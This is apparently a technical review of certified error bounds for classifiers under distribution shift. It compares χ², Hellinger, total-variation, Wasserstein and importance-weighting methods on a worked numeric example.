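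*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that, for a small shift, the worst-case w is the same straight-line function of the loss under a family of smooth divergences as under χ², up to smaller terms. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a review of the field, gives a matching expansion of the worst-case average for bounded losses. In the running example, the model's error is 0.078 under the worst distribution with the same KL divergence as Q, compared with 0.0767 for χ², so switching divergences would gain little here.

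### When the condition fails

For a large enough χ², the equality formula gives some inputs a negative share. The worst-case density is then a straight line in g, cut off at zero:

w = c · max(g − η, 0)

Inputs with g below the cut-off η disappear from Q, and the constant c makes w average to 1. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the worst-case error as the smallest value, over all η, of

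η + κ · √E_P[max(g − η, 0)²]

Each η gives a valid bound, because g is at most η + max(g − η, 0) and the uncentred bound applies to the second term. For a non-negative g, setting η = 0 gives the uncentred bound. If the equality condition holds, the best η below the smallest value of g gives the centred bound. The uncentred bound is therefore loose mostly because 0 is a poor choice of η. In the running example with group rates, the best η is −0.25.

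As χ² grows, the best η rises. It reaches 0.02, the error rate on common inputs, at χ² = 6.02, and beyond that the worst-case distribution has no common inputs. For finite lists of outcomes, *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* gives the answer without a search over η. Its formulas are for the lowest average, so one applies them to −g. For χ² between 6.02 and 19, the worst-case error is

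0.133 + 0.119 · √(0.30·χ² − 0.70)

where 0.133 and 0.119 are the mean and standard deviation of the error rate among uncommon and rare inputs, and 0.30 is their combined share of P.

| χ² | Centred bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0743 | 0.0767 | 0.0767 |
| 6.02 | 0.259 | 0.259 |
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.314 |
| 19 | 0.418 | 0.400 |
| 50 | 0.644 | 0.400 |

At χ² = 10, the worst-case distribution is 27% uncommon and 73% rare inputs. Once χ² reaches 19, it contains only rare inputs, and the error can't rise any further. The centred bound is only slightly loose just after its condition fails, but it keeps growing after the true worst-case error has stopped rising.

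For the reversed shift in the earlier table, the formula for the lowest error gives 0.0313, but reaching that value would require giving rare inputs a negative share. The lowest possible error is 0.0320, which the reversed shift attains even though its correlation is −0.97 rather than −1.

### McDiarmid's margin against the exact one

For an average of n 0-1 mistake indicators, McDiarmid's tail bound is exp(−2nt²), which equals exp(−nt²/(2σ²)) with each indicator's variance σ² set to ¼. This is the largest variance a 0-1 variable can have, and it occurs only when the error rate e is one half. At e = 0.054 the variance is 0.051, about a fifth as large.

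A smaller constant can replace the ¼. A variable X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with proxy variance v if E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, discuss the smallest v that works for a 0-1 variable with mean e:

v = (½ − e) / ln((1 − e)/e)

The sub-Gaussian variance proxy equals the true variance only at e = ½. The resulting tail bound is the Kearns–Saul inequality. According to *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012), this bound improves on Hoeffding's inequality except when every variable's mean is at the midpoint of its range, where the two bounds are the same.

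At e = 0.054, v is 0.156, still three times the variance, because one constant has to work for every λ. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) notes that the constant is determined by λ = 2·ln((1 − e)/e), which is 5.7 here. That value corresponds to an observed error of 0.946 when the true error is 0.054. Such an event can't make a certificate fail, since a certificate fails only if the observed error is too low.

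When e is below one half, the true variance is a large enough v to bound the chance that the observed error is too low. Arbel and colleagues show that the v needed, as a function of λ, has a single peak, which is at a positive λ for such e. The bound on low observed errors uses only negative λ, where the required v never exceeds the variance.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ², and it works for any variable between 0 and 1, in both directions:

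Pr(deviation ≥ t) ≤ exp(−n·t² / (2(σ² + t/3)))

0-1 mistakes also allow an exact method. If the true error is p, the number of mistakes in 2,000 samples has a binomial distribution. An observed error of 0.054 means 108 mistakes, and the exact limit is the largest p for which 108 or fewer mistakes have a probability of at least 5%. The table compares the methods. Where the variance depends on the unknown error, we solve for that error. The last column applies the centred bound for 0-1 mistakes.

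| Method | Margin | Limit under P | Certificate under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.156 |
| Kearns–Saul | 0.023 | 0.077 | 0.149 |
| Bernstein | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.137 |
| Chernoff | 0.013 | 0.067 | 0.136 |
| Exact binomial | 0.009 | 0.063 | 0.129 |

The exact binomial limit gives the same certificate from 2,000 samples as McDiarmid's inequality gave from 20,000. McDiarmid's margin is about six times the exact margin at an observed error of 1%, three times at 5.4%, and 1.5 times at 50%. The gap remains at 50% because all the exponential bounds are somewhat loose. For 0-1 loss, there is little reason to use anything but the binomial limit.

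For other losses between 0 and 1, the binomial limit isn't available, and the variance has to be estimated from the sample. The lower confidence limit in Zou and colleagues has the usual two terms, one proportional to the sample standard deviation divided by √n and a smaller one proportional to the range divided by n. They leave the constant unspecified and calibrate it in practice, which is reasonable for ranking responses but not for a certificate. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proved versions with explicit constants. For the earlier loss with a sample mean of 0.054 and a sample variance of 0.007, their limits on the mean and the standard deviation lower the certificate from 0.137 to 0.104, with the same samples and confidence.

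### Why both halves are rarely tight together

McDiarmid's margin is near its tightest for a classifier that is wrong half the time. The centred bound can also be exact for such a classifier, but there is no practical need to certify one. For an accurate classifier, the margin is loose under any shift.

The binomial limit fixes this, as the actual failure rates of the 5% certificates show. Under the worst shift for 0-1 mistakes, the true error rises to 0.116. The binomial certificate falls below that error in just under 5% of reference samples, so both of its parts are tight. The McDiarmid certificate falls below it in fewer than two samples in a hundred million. Under the example's own Q, where the error is 0.076, even the binomial certificate fails less than once in ten billion samples. Almost all of its remaining slack comes from allowing for the worst shift when the actual shift is to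 Q.

Another option is to estimate the worst-case error in one step, by reweighting the sample to make its average error as large as the divergence limit allows. In *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, Li (2026) finds that the required sample size can be independent of P if the divergence grows faster than linearly in the density ratio, as χ² does. For divergences that grow only linearly, such as total variation, the required sample size can be arbitrarily large for some P, whatever the method. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) prove that for χ², the gap between the worst-case error of a model trained this way and the lowest achievable worst-case error shrinks like 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. With χ², a large sample can therefore give a good estimate of the worst-case error, though the error under the actual Q may be lower.

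Using group error rates brings the worst case much closer to the actual error, but these rates are harder to estimate from samples than the overall error rate. Suppose the 2,000 samples contain 28 mistakes on 1,400 common inputs, 40 on 500 uncommon ones and 40 on 100 rare ones. If we divide the 5% failure probability equally among the three groups, the binomial upper limits on their error rates are 0.030, 0.110 and 0.511. The worst-case error never falls when a group's error rate rises, so putting these limits into the centred bound gives a valid certificate.

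| Choice of g | True error under Q | Bound with exact error rates | Certificate from 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 mistake | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.129 |
| Error rate of the kind | 0.076 | 0.0767 | 0.103 |

With 0-1 mistakes, 0.040 of the excess comes from the bound and 0.014 from sampling. With group rates, less than 0.001 comes from the bound and 0.026 from sampling. The group certificate is lower overall, but it depends on the error rate within each kind staying the same.

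This trade-off is common because the shifts that nearly attain the centred bound move probability toward high-error inputs, which are rare in the reference sample if the classifier is good. Labelling more of these inputs is therefore more useful than enlarging the whole sample. Labelling another 400 rare inputs from P would lower the certificate from 0.103 to 0.096 if they had the same 40% error rate.

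## When the norm is infinite or too large

Suppose that 2% of the inputs in use are of a kind that never occurs under P, such as scans from a new type of machine, and the other 98% follow the Q of the running example. No density ratio exists, so κ is infinite and neither the uncentred nor the centred bound applies. Yet even if the classifier gets every new input wrong, its error is only 0.98 × 0.076 + 0.02 = 0.094.

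If someone can recognise the new inputs and knows their share, the simplest method is to count them all as mistakes and apply the centred bound to the rest. This gives an error bound of 0.98 × 0.1156 + 0.02 = 0.133. The other methods replace κ with a different measure of the shift, and each has its own assumption and drawback.

### Capping or cutting the ratio

If w never exceeds B and g is never negative, replacing w with B in E_P[w·g] gives

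E_Q[g] ≤ B · E_P[g]

In the running example B is 2, so the error under Q is at most 0.108. This is lower than the 0.116 from the centred bound because this bound is proportional to the error under P, while the centred bound shrinks only like the square root of that error. For this shift, the maximum ratio gives the better bound whenever the error under P is below 6.9%.

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) uses the same inequality to study how much harder a shift makes learning. To get an error of ε under Q, it is enough to train until the error under P is ε/B. So a problem that is efficiently learnable without a shift remains efficiently learnable with one, and the number of training samples needed grows only polynomially in B. This result requires B to be finite, but B is infinite for many ordinary shifts.

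Hölder's inequality covers the cases between κ and B. For any p > 1,

E_Q[g] ≤ (E_P[w^p])^(1/p) · (E_P[|g|^q])^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Setting p = 2 gives the uncentred bound, and letting p grow without limit gives the bound that uses the maximum ratio. For 0-1 mistakes with error e, the second factor is e^(1 − 1/p), so a larger p makes this factor smaller when e is low but makes the bound more sensitive to extreme ratios. In the running example, p = 4 gives a bound of 0.128.

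When heavy tails make κ infinite, a value of p below 2 can still give a finite bound. If P is a standard normal distribution and Q has the same mean and twice the variance, κ is infinite, but the norm for p = 1.5 is 1.12. With an error of 5.4% under P, the bound on the error under Q is 0.42, and the best choice of p lowers it only to 0.37. No p above 1 gives a finite norm if Q puts positive probability on inputs that are absent from P.

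Cutting the ratio at a threshold handles both problems. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, split the inputs into those with w ≤ t and the rest. On the first set w is at most t, and on the second g is at most its largest possible value M, so

E_Q[g] ≤ t · E_P[g] + M · Q(w > t)

Inputs absent from P count as having an infinite ratio. In one of the paper's examples, P is uniform on n values and Q is uniform on those values plus one more. With n = 49, the extra value makes up 2% of Q and every other ratio is 0.98, so if the error under P is 5.4%, the error under Q is at most 0.98 × 0.054 + 0.02 = 0.073. For the mixture at the start of this section, the largest finite ratio is 1.96, and using it as the cutoff gives a bound of 1.96 × 0.054 + 0.02 = 0.126. For the normal distribution with doubled variance, a cutoff of t = 2.5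 gives a bound of 0.247, which is much tighter than the one from Hölder's inequality.

This bound counts some probability twice, because the first term already allows for errors on inputs above the threshold. Charging only the excess gives

E_Q[g] ≤ t · E_P[g] + M · (Q(w > t) − t · P(w > t))

In the running example, t = 1.2 now gives 0.0648 + 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.105. A classifier that got all the rare inputs and 1.6% of the uncommon ones wrong would have an error of 5.4% under P and 10.5% under Q. So 0.105 is the lowest bound possible from the shift and the error rate alone. For the doubled variance, the corresponding value is 0.173.

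Using a threshold requires knowing how much of Q lies above it. If only κ is known, Markov's inequality gives Q(w > t) ≤ κ²/t, since the Q-average of w is κ². The best t then gives a bound of 2κ√e for 0-1 mistakes, twice the uncentred bound. Simchowitz and colleagues write χ² instead of κ² in this step, which is too small. In the running example, χ²/1.9 is 0.039, but 10% of Q has a ratio above 1.9.

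*Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) puts several of these methods in one framework. A cap on w and a limit on an f-divergence both constrain the distribution of w under P, and one can derive the worst-case error from whichever constraint one can justify.

### Total variation and Hellinger distance

Total variation distance never exceeds 1 and needs no density ratio. If g lies between 0 and M,

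|E_Q[g] − E_P[g]| ≤ M · TV(P, Q)

For the running example, this gives a bound of 0.054 + 0.10 = 0.154. The bound is simple, but it adds the same 0.10 however rare mistakes are under P. A classifier with no errors under P would still get a bound of 0.10, although it would have no errors under this Q either.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a paper on language models that may decline to answer, uses total variation to bound the added risk when test problems differ from the calibration problems. A sharper version of the bound uses only the largest increase, over all thresholds, in how often the model gives a wrong answer with a score below the threshold. Both versions bound the average risk over calibration sets, so the risk after one particular calibration can be higher.

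Hellinger distance H also lies between 0 and 1. For a finite list of inputs,

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)·Q(x))

It is 1 when P and Q have no inputs in common. Write c for 1 − H² and s for √(1 − c²). For 0-1 mistakes, a bound by Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, then simplifies to

√(error under Q) ≤ c · √e + s · √(1 − e)

as long as c is at least √e. In the running example H is 0.086, c is 0.9926 and s is 0.121. The right-hand side is 0.348, and its square is 0.121.

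The table compares the methods for 0-1 mistakes. The last column adds the 2% of new inputs.

| Method | Measure of the shift in the running example | Running example | With 2% new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut ratio, excess only | full distribution of w | 0.105 | 0.123 |
| Maximum ratio | B = 2 | 0.108 | no bound |
| Cut ratio, leftover charged in full | t = 2 | 0.108 | 0.126 |
| Centred bound | χ² = 0.0743 | 0.116 | no bound |
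| Hellinger | H = 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.167 |
| Hölder, p = 4 | norm = 1.141 | 0.128 | no bound |
| Total variation | TV = 0.10 | 0.154 | 0.166 |
| True error | | 0.076 | at most 0.094 |

Which bound is smaller depends on the size of the shift. If the mean of a normal distribution moves by one standard deviation, a 5.4% error gives a centred bound of 0.35 and a Hellinger bound of 0.44. At two standard deviations, the Hellinger bound is 0.84, while the centred bound is 1.7, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Hellinger distance is therefore most useful when κ is finite but large.

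Converting one distance into another makes the bound much looser. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022), which uses Hellinger distance to certify that a model stays fair after a shift, quotes the inequalities H² ≤ TV ≤ √2·H. If we know only that TV is 0.10, H could be as large as 0.316, which would raise the Hellinger bound from 0.121 to 0.40. KL divergence can also replace total variation through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), which gives 0.180 here. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise starts from a standard relation between distance and risk and derives separate bounds for KL and squared Hellinger divergence.

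### How Weber and colleagues proved and tested their certificate

Their proof treats each distribution as a vector, the square root of its density. These vectors, ψ_P and ψ_Q, have length 1, and their inner product is c. Let f = M − g, which is never negative, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of g under P. The argument, which adapts a technique from quantum chemistry, has three steps:

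1. Take the three vectors ψ_Q, ψ_P and f·ψ_P and write their inner products in a 3 × 3 table, called a Gram matrix. The determinant of such a matrix is never negative.
2. The only unknown entry is x, the inner product of ψ_Q and f·ψ_P. The determinant is a quadratic in x, so x must lie between its two roots. The lower root is c(M − μ) − sσ.
3. By Cauchy–Schwarz, x is at most √(E_Q[f]·E_P[f]). Combining this with the lower root limits E_Q[f] from below, and therefore g from above.

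The result, after some rearrangement, is

E_Q[g] ≤ M − (c(M − μ) − sσ)² / (M − μ)

provided that c(M − μ) is at least sσ. The formula uses only the mean, variance and maximum of the loss, so the model can be a black box and the loss need not be smooth. A similar formula limits the average loss from below.

For finite samples, Weber and colleagues bound the mean with Hoeffding's inequality and the standard deviation with an inequality by Maurer and Pontil, giving each bound half of the failure probability. In the running example, with 2,000 samples and δ = 0.05, these bounds give a certificate of 0.165. The exact binomial bound on the error would lower it to 0.134, and they acknowledge that sharper inequalities could help.

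The printed corollary omits the margin for the mean. At H = 0, it would imply that the true error is at most the observed error with probability 1 − δ, which is false. The limits in the appendix are correct, so the mistake is easy to fix. But if the experiments used the printed formula, the curves for the smallest data set (2,000 examples) would be about 0.036 too low.

Those experiments were the main advance in 2022. The largest data set in Weber and colleagues' survey of earlier certificates was MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. They certified EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of images, and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, which has ten. For text, they certified BERT on Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on SNLI, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another. All their certificates were for 99% confidence and covered both 0-1 loss and a smooth loss based on the Jensen–Shannon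 divergence.

They also certified AUC for pairs of classes, such as water ouzels (a kind of bird) and stoves. The distance for AUC, like the density ratio, applies to pairs of inputs. If each class shifts by at most ρ, the Hellinger distance for pairs is at most √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)), which is about 1.4 times ρ for small shifts.

The comparison of the certificates with actual errors used 100,000 random label distributions for CIFAR-10 and Yelp, generated by subsampling classes, removing them or adding unseen ones. The errors stayed within the certified limits by a clear margin, because random shifts rarely come close to the worst one and the certificate covers every kind of shift at the same distance, not just changes in label frequencies.

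In the Colored MNIST test, the training images show the digits 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, and the test images reverse the colours. The classifier learns the colours and fails when they are reversed. Weber and colleagues mixed a share γ of training images with a share 1 − γ of colour-reversed ones. The two sets don't overlap, so χ² is infinite for any γ below 1, but H is only √(1 − √γ). Weber and colleagues found the certificates quite tight here.

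If the classifier is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the flipped ones, its error is 1 − γ, and the Hellinger and total variation bounds both equal exactly 1 − γ. The test therefore shows that a bound can still work without overlap, but it doesn't show that the Hellinger bound is better than the total variation bound.

The user has to supply the distance H. Under covariate shift, H could in principle be estimated from unlabelled inputs, but Weber and colleagues say that estimating such divergences in practice is largely an open problem. The 99% confidence accounts only for sampling error, so the certificate is wrong if the distance is wrong.

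Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, extended the method to language models that retrieve documents before answering, and included the missing margin for the mean. They tested Llama-2-7b on four text-generation data sets with four retrieval systems, using a loss based on overlap with a reference text. They then shifted the test sets by reweighting examples, and the certificates held. The certified bounds rose roughly linearly with H and stayed informative up to H = 0.2, which allows about 7.8% of inputs to be of a kind absent from P, according to the Colored MNIST formula. The user still has to supply the distance, which Kang and colleagues could calculate because they had chosen the weights.

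### Wasserstein distance and smooth models

Small physical changes, such as slightly brighter images, can leave P and Q with no inputs in common. Total variation and Hellinger distance are then both 1, although every input has barely moved. Wasserstein distance W, the average distance that the mass must move, stays small. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance (L is called its Lipschitz constant),

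|E_Q[g] − E_P[g]| ≤ L · W(P, Q)

The Wasserstein bound is hard to apply because it depends on the loss's Lipschitz constant L. The 0-1 loss has no finite L because it jumps at the decision boundary, so the table has no Wasserstein entry. For a smooth loss, L depends on the network. Computing it exactly is NP-hard for common architectures, and the usual upper bound is the product of all the layers' norms, which can grow quickly with depth.

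The error under Q can still be bounded despite the jump. If mass moves by W on average, at most a share W/R of it can move further than R, so the error under Q is at most the probability under P of falling within R of a mistake, plus W/R. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) evaluates its bound at 30 values of such a radius for a related problem, the probability that a new point falls outside the convex hull of 500 earlier ones. With W at most 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, the bound was 0.2088. Two deliberately harmful shifts produced actual risks of 0.0719 and 0.1178, so the bound was less than twice the larger risk. *Concave Certificates* (2026) instead bounds the worst case using the maximal rate at which the loss changes. It also derives a lower bound on the worst case by moving part of each sample point's weight to a new location.

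Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger certificate with two based on Wasserstein distance, one using the model's Lipschitz constant and the other using the Lipschitz constant of its gradient. The data came from two normal distributions in the plane, and the shift moved every point by the same vector d. Then W is the length of d, and H is √(1 − exp(−|d|²/8)), so all three certificates could be compared on the same shift. All three approached the original loss as d shrank, but the gradient-based certificate soon became uninformative as d grew. Both Wasserstein certificates also loosened as the networks got wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

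The choice of data favoured Hellinger distance because the points were spread widely relative to the shift. With a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.5 gives a Hellinger distance H of 0.175, and an error of 5.4% can rise to at most 21.6%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same shift would give H = 0.98 and no useful bound, while the Wasserstein distance W would still be 0.5. Wasserstein distance suits small shifts of tightly clustered data, provided the model is simple enough for its Lipschitz constant L to be known and modest.

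### Divergences restricted to a model class

Total variation considers every possible event, including many that have nothing to do with the model. A smaller measure considers only the sets of inputs on which two models from a given class disagree:

d = max over h, h′ of |Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)|

Up to a constant factor, this is the HΔH-divergence, introduced by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. It is never larger than total variation and, as *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, one can estimate it from a finite number of unlabelled inputs, which is difficult for total variation. The bound is

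error under Q ≤ error under P + d + λ

where λ is the smallest combined error under P and Q that any one model in the class achieves.

Suppose that every model in the class treats the 2% of new inputs exactly like common ones. They then count as common inputs in d. But if their correct labels differ from those of common inputs, every model in the class gets them wrong, and this error is included in λ, where it can't be detected from unlabelled data.

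Wang and Mao give a version of the bound for losses between 0 and 1 that replaces d with √(2D), where D is a KL divergence restricted to the class. The full KL divergence in the running example is 0.0315, which would make that term 0.251. To match total variation, the restriction would have to reduce D to 0.005, about a sixth of the full value. They also show how to replace λ with the error of one distribution's true labelling rule on the other. But P's rule is arbitrary on inputs that do not occur under P, as *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out for an earlier bound of this type.

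*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) restates a practical bound by Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg. It requires training a second model to agree with the first on data from P and disagree with it on data from Q. The difference between the two disagreement rates replaces d. The sampling margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Each labelled example from P affects both the observed error and the disagreement rate, so its contribution can vary by 2/n instead of 1/n. With 2,000 samples from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.061. Because λ is still unknown, Mishra and Liu describe the bound as only a qualitative relationship.

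Simchowitz and colleagues avoid λ by assuming that the class contains the true function and that only the inputs shift. For squared error, they replace B with the largest ratio, over all models in the class, of the average squared difference from the truth under Q to the same average under P. This ratio can be finite even when no density ratio exists. For example, P could put half its probability on each of −1 and 1, Q could be uniform between them, and the models could be straight lines through zero. The average of x² is then 1 under P and 1/3 under Q, so the error beyond unavoidable noise is a third as large under Q as under P.

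Their main result is for predictions that add a simple function of some features to a complex function of others. Suppose the maximum density ratio is 50 for all the features together but 2 for those in the complex function alone, and the excess squared error under P is 0.01. The standard bound under Q is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. If the simple function's error is only 0.0001, their bound is 2 × (50 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.05. In experiments on image classification and robot imitation, neural networks also performed better under shifts in simple features than in complex ones, although their predictions don't necessarily have this additive form.

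## Reweighting the reference data instead

A worst-case certificate covers every shift up to a given size. Importance weighting instead estimates the error under one particular shift, by weighting each labelled reference sample by the density ratio w at its input. This requires knowing w for every sample rather than a single κ.

In return, importance weighting can distinguish between shifts of the same size. For each of the four distributions compared earlier, the weighted average is close to the true error.

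### The weighted average and its variance

The estimate from n reference samples is

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ)·g(xᵢ)

The weighted estimate is unbiased, because the P-average of w·g is the Q-average of g. Suppose again that 2,000 samples contain 28 mistakes on common inputs, 40 on uncommon ones and 40 on rare ones. The weighted count of these 108 mistakes is 0.857 × 28 + 1.2 × 40 + 2 × 40 = 152, so the estimated error under Q is 152/2,000 = 0.076.

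The variance of the estimate is

(E_P[w²g²] − E_Q[g]²) / n

For a loss between 0 and 1, this variance is at most κ²/n. In the running example E_P[w²g²] is 0.119, so the standard error is √(0.1133/2,000) = 0.0075. The general bound κ/√n gives 0.023, about three times as large, because it allows for a loss of 1 on every input. With a normal approximation, the 95% upper limit is 0.088. The best worst-case certificate for 0-1 mistakes from the same data was 0.129.

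Practitioners often summarise the precision lost by weighting as an effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of sample i. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, prove that it lies between 1 and n and that its ratio to n tends to 1/κ². For the 2,000 samples here, the effective sample size is 1,862.

That figure is too optimistic for this classifier. About 1,240 labelled inputs drawn directly from Q would give the same standard error, because the largest weights fall on the inputs where mistakes are most common. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it doesn't account for where the mistakes fall. Like κ, it is also hard to estimate from a sample. For the three-standard-deviation mean shift discussed earlier, 10,000 samples would typically give an effective sample size of several dozen,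 while n/κ² is about 1.2.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n gives the self-normalised estimate. It always stays within the range of the loss, but it has a small bias. In the running example, it lowers the standard error slightly, from 0.0075 to 0.0073. Cortes and colleagues prove that the two kinds of weights are close with high probability when κ is finite.

### Guarantees for a finite sample

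A standard error is not a guarantee. If no weight exceeds M, each weighted loss lies between 0 and M, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided margin of

M · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Cortes and colleagues start from the two-sided version and then use Bernstein's inequality to replace most of the dependence on M with the second moment:

error under Q ≤ weighted average + 2M·ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2κ²·ln(1/δ)/n)

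M now appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n. With 2,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the second bound is smaller than the simpler one when M is more than about twice κ. In the running example, M is 2 and κ is 1.04, so the simpler bound is slightly smaller.

Their full theorem has a parameter that trades higher moments of w against the error. At one extreme, the variance term uses κ², as above. At the other, it uses M times the error under Q, which is much smaller than κ² for a good classifier. The error then appears on both sides of the inequality, so one solves for it.

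For non-negative losses, the one-sided inequality of Eshima and colleagues also applies to the weighted average, without requiring a maximum weight. The margin is √(2·E_P[w²g²]·ln(1/δ)/n). The second moment E_P[w²g²] is unknown, but either κ² or the product of M and the error can replace it.

| Method | Quantities needed | Upper limit on error under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation (no guarantee) | sample only | 0.088 |
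| Hoeffding-type | M | 0.131 |
| Bernstein-type | M and κ² | 0.135 |
| Bernstein-type, variance limited by M × error | M | 0.102 |
| One-sided | κ² | 0.133 |
| One-sided, second moment limited by M × error | M | 0.101 |

The worst-case certificate from group error rates was 0.103. Requiring a finite-sample guarantee therefore removes most of the apparent advantage of weighting in this example, at least for a user who can justify the groups.

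Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the class of models contains one that is always wrong, then the largest gap between true and weighted error is at least √(χ²/(4n)) with at least a fixed probability, which is below half a percent. The always-wrong model's weighted error is the average weight, which fluctuates around 1 with variance χ²/n. Self-normalising would return exactly 1 for this model, so the bound applies to the plain weighted average, not to every possible method.

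### Unbounded weights

Weights are often unbounded, for example when two normal distributions differ only in their means. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a blog post on the Cortes paper, points out that if the means are close, the very large weights occur only where both distributions have almost no probability. With means 0.05 standard deviations apart, κ is 1.001.

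For this case, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that needs only a finite κ and covers every model in a class at once. The margin is proportional to κ and shrinks like n^(−3/8), up to a logarithmic factor, instead of n^(−1/2), so halving the margin takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of 4 times. The constants are also large. With 2,000 samples, δ = 0.05 and the simplest possible class, the margin in the running example would be 0.38.

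The exponent 3/8 comes from a simplification late in the proof. The proof writes the average loss as an integral, over all thresholds, of the probability that the loss exceeds the threshold, and controls all those probabilities together. This gives a deviation of the form ε·√(1 − ½·ln ε), which Cortes and colleagues replace with the larger but simpler ε^(3/4). Without that replacement, the rate is n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors. They mention that a more precise, less readable version converges faster.

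Their simulation compares a finite κ with an infinite one in two experiments that differ only in the ratio of the reference spread to the shifted spread. The reference data come from an even mixture of two normal distributions centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the shifted data from a mixture centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2). Labels are positive inside the unit circle and negative outside. The learner picks the tangent to the circle that has the lowest weighted error.

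With a ratio of 0.75, the error falls fairly quickly as the sample grows, but with a ratio of 0.3 it is still close to 50% at 5,000 training points and varies widely across the 40 runs. κ is finite only when the ratio exceeds 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which is the earlier condition that Q's variance be less than twice P's. Because w is unbounded in both experiments, a bound based on the maximum weight could not have predicted the difference.

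Cortes and colleagues explain the failure with a simpler pair of distributions, both centred at zero. The reference distribution has a standard deviation of 1, and the shifted distribution has a standard deviation of 10. The most extreme of n reference points has a weight that grows almost in proportion to n, so a handful of points determine which model is chosen.

Large shifts in the mean cause a failure that is harder to notice. Suppose the mean increases by five standard deviations and there are 2,000 reference samples. The largest sample is usually about 3.4 standard deviations above the reference mean, and Q has only about 5% of its probability below that point. The average weight will then typically be near 0.05 instead of 1, so a model that is wrong on every input would appear to have an error of about 5%, with a small estimated standard error.

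An average weight far from 1 is a useful warning, and self-normalising would remove it. But the warning doesn't always appear. The small group considered earlier makes up one in a million inputs under P and 1% under Q, and a sample that misses it still has an average weight of about 0.99.

### Clipping

The common remedy for extreme weights is to clip them, replacing w with min(w, t) for some threshold t. For a non-negative loss this can only lower the expected estimate, by

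E_P[max(w − t, 0)·g]

In the running example, clipping at t = 1.2 affects only the rare inputs. It reduces the standard error from 0.0075 to 0.0057 but lowers the expected estimate from 0.076 to 0.060, so at this sample size it adds more bias than it removes in standard error. If the loss never exceeds 1, the bias is at most Q(w > t) − t·P(w > t), the same excess as in the cut-ratio bound of the previous section. Adding this excess, 0.04 here, to 0.060 gives a valid upper limit of 0.10 before any sampling margin.

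Clipping is common in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a decision rule would have performed from data recorded under a different rule. Here w may be known exactly, because a system that randomises its decisions can log their probabilities. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, compare several ways of controlling large weights and bound the clipping bias by κ²/t. Since w − t is never more than w²/(4t), this bound can be tightened to κ²/(4t). The clipping threshold they list grows like √(nκ²/ln(1/δ)), which is about 27 in the running example. Nothing would be clipped there, because no weight exceeds 2.

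A threshold of this size makes the bias shrink at the same n^(−1/2) rate as the sampling error. A fixed threshold, or a fixed percentage of capped samples, leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. In the 0.75 simulation, Cortes and colleagues found that capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect capping to help less when the large weights are real than when they are artefacts of estimating w. It worked better to sort the samples by weight, divide them into bands and give each sample its band's average weight. The number of bands, chosen by cross-validation, determines where the method falls between equal weights and full weighting.

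Weighting can be unnecessary in training even when it is needed in evaluation. Ma and colleagues study kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function with a penalty on its complexity. If w is at most B, the unweighted method is close to the best possible, provided the penalty accounts for B. If only κ is bounded, they clip the weights at √(nκ²) and again get close to the best possible rate. For a model with D parameters, the squared error shrinks like κ²D/n, and they point out that the Cortes analysis would give only the square root of that. Evaluation still needs the weights because the unweighted average loss of a fixed model estimates its error under P, however much data there is.

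### The best accuracy any method can reach

Metelli and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every estimator, weighted or not. For κ² of at least 3, δ below ¼ and enough samples, some shift and some function with values between −1 and 1 make the estimate wrong by at least

√(κ²·ln(1/δ) / (6n))

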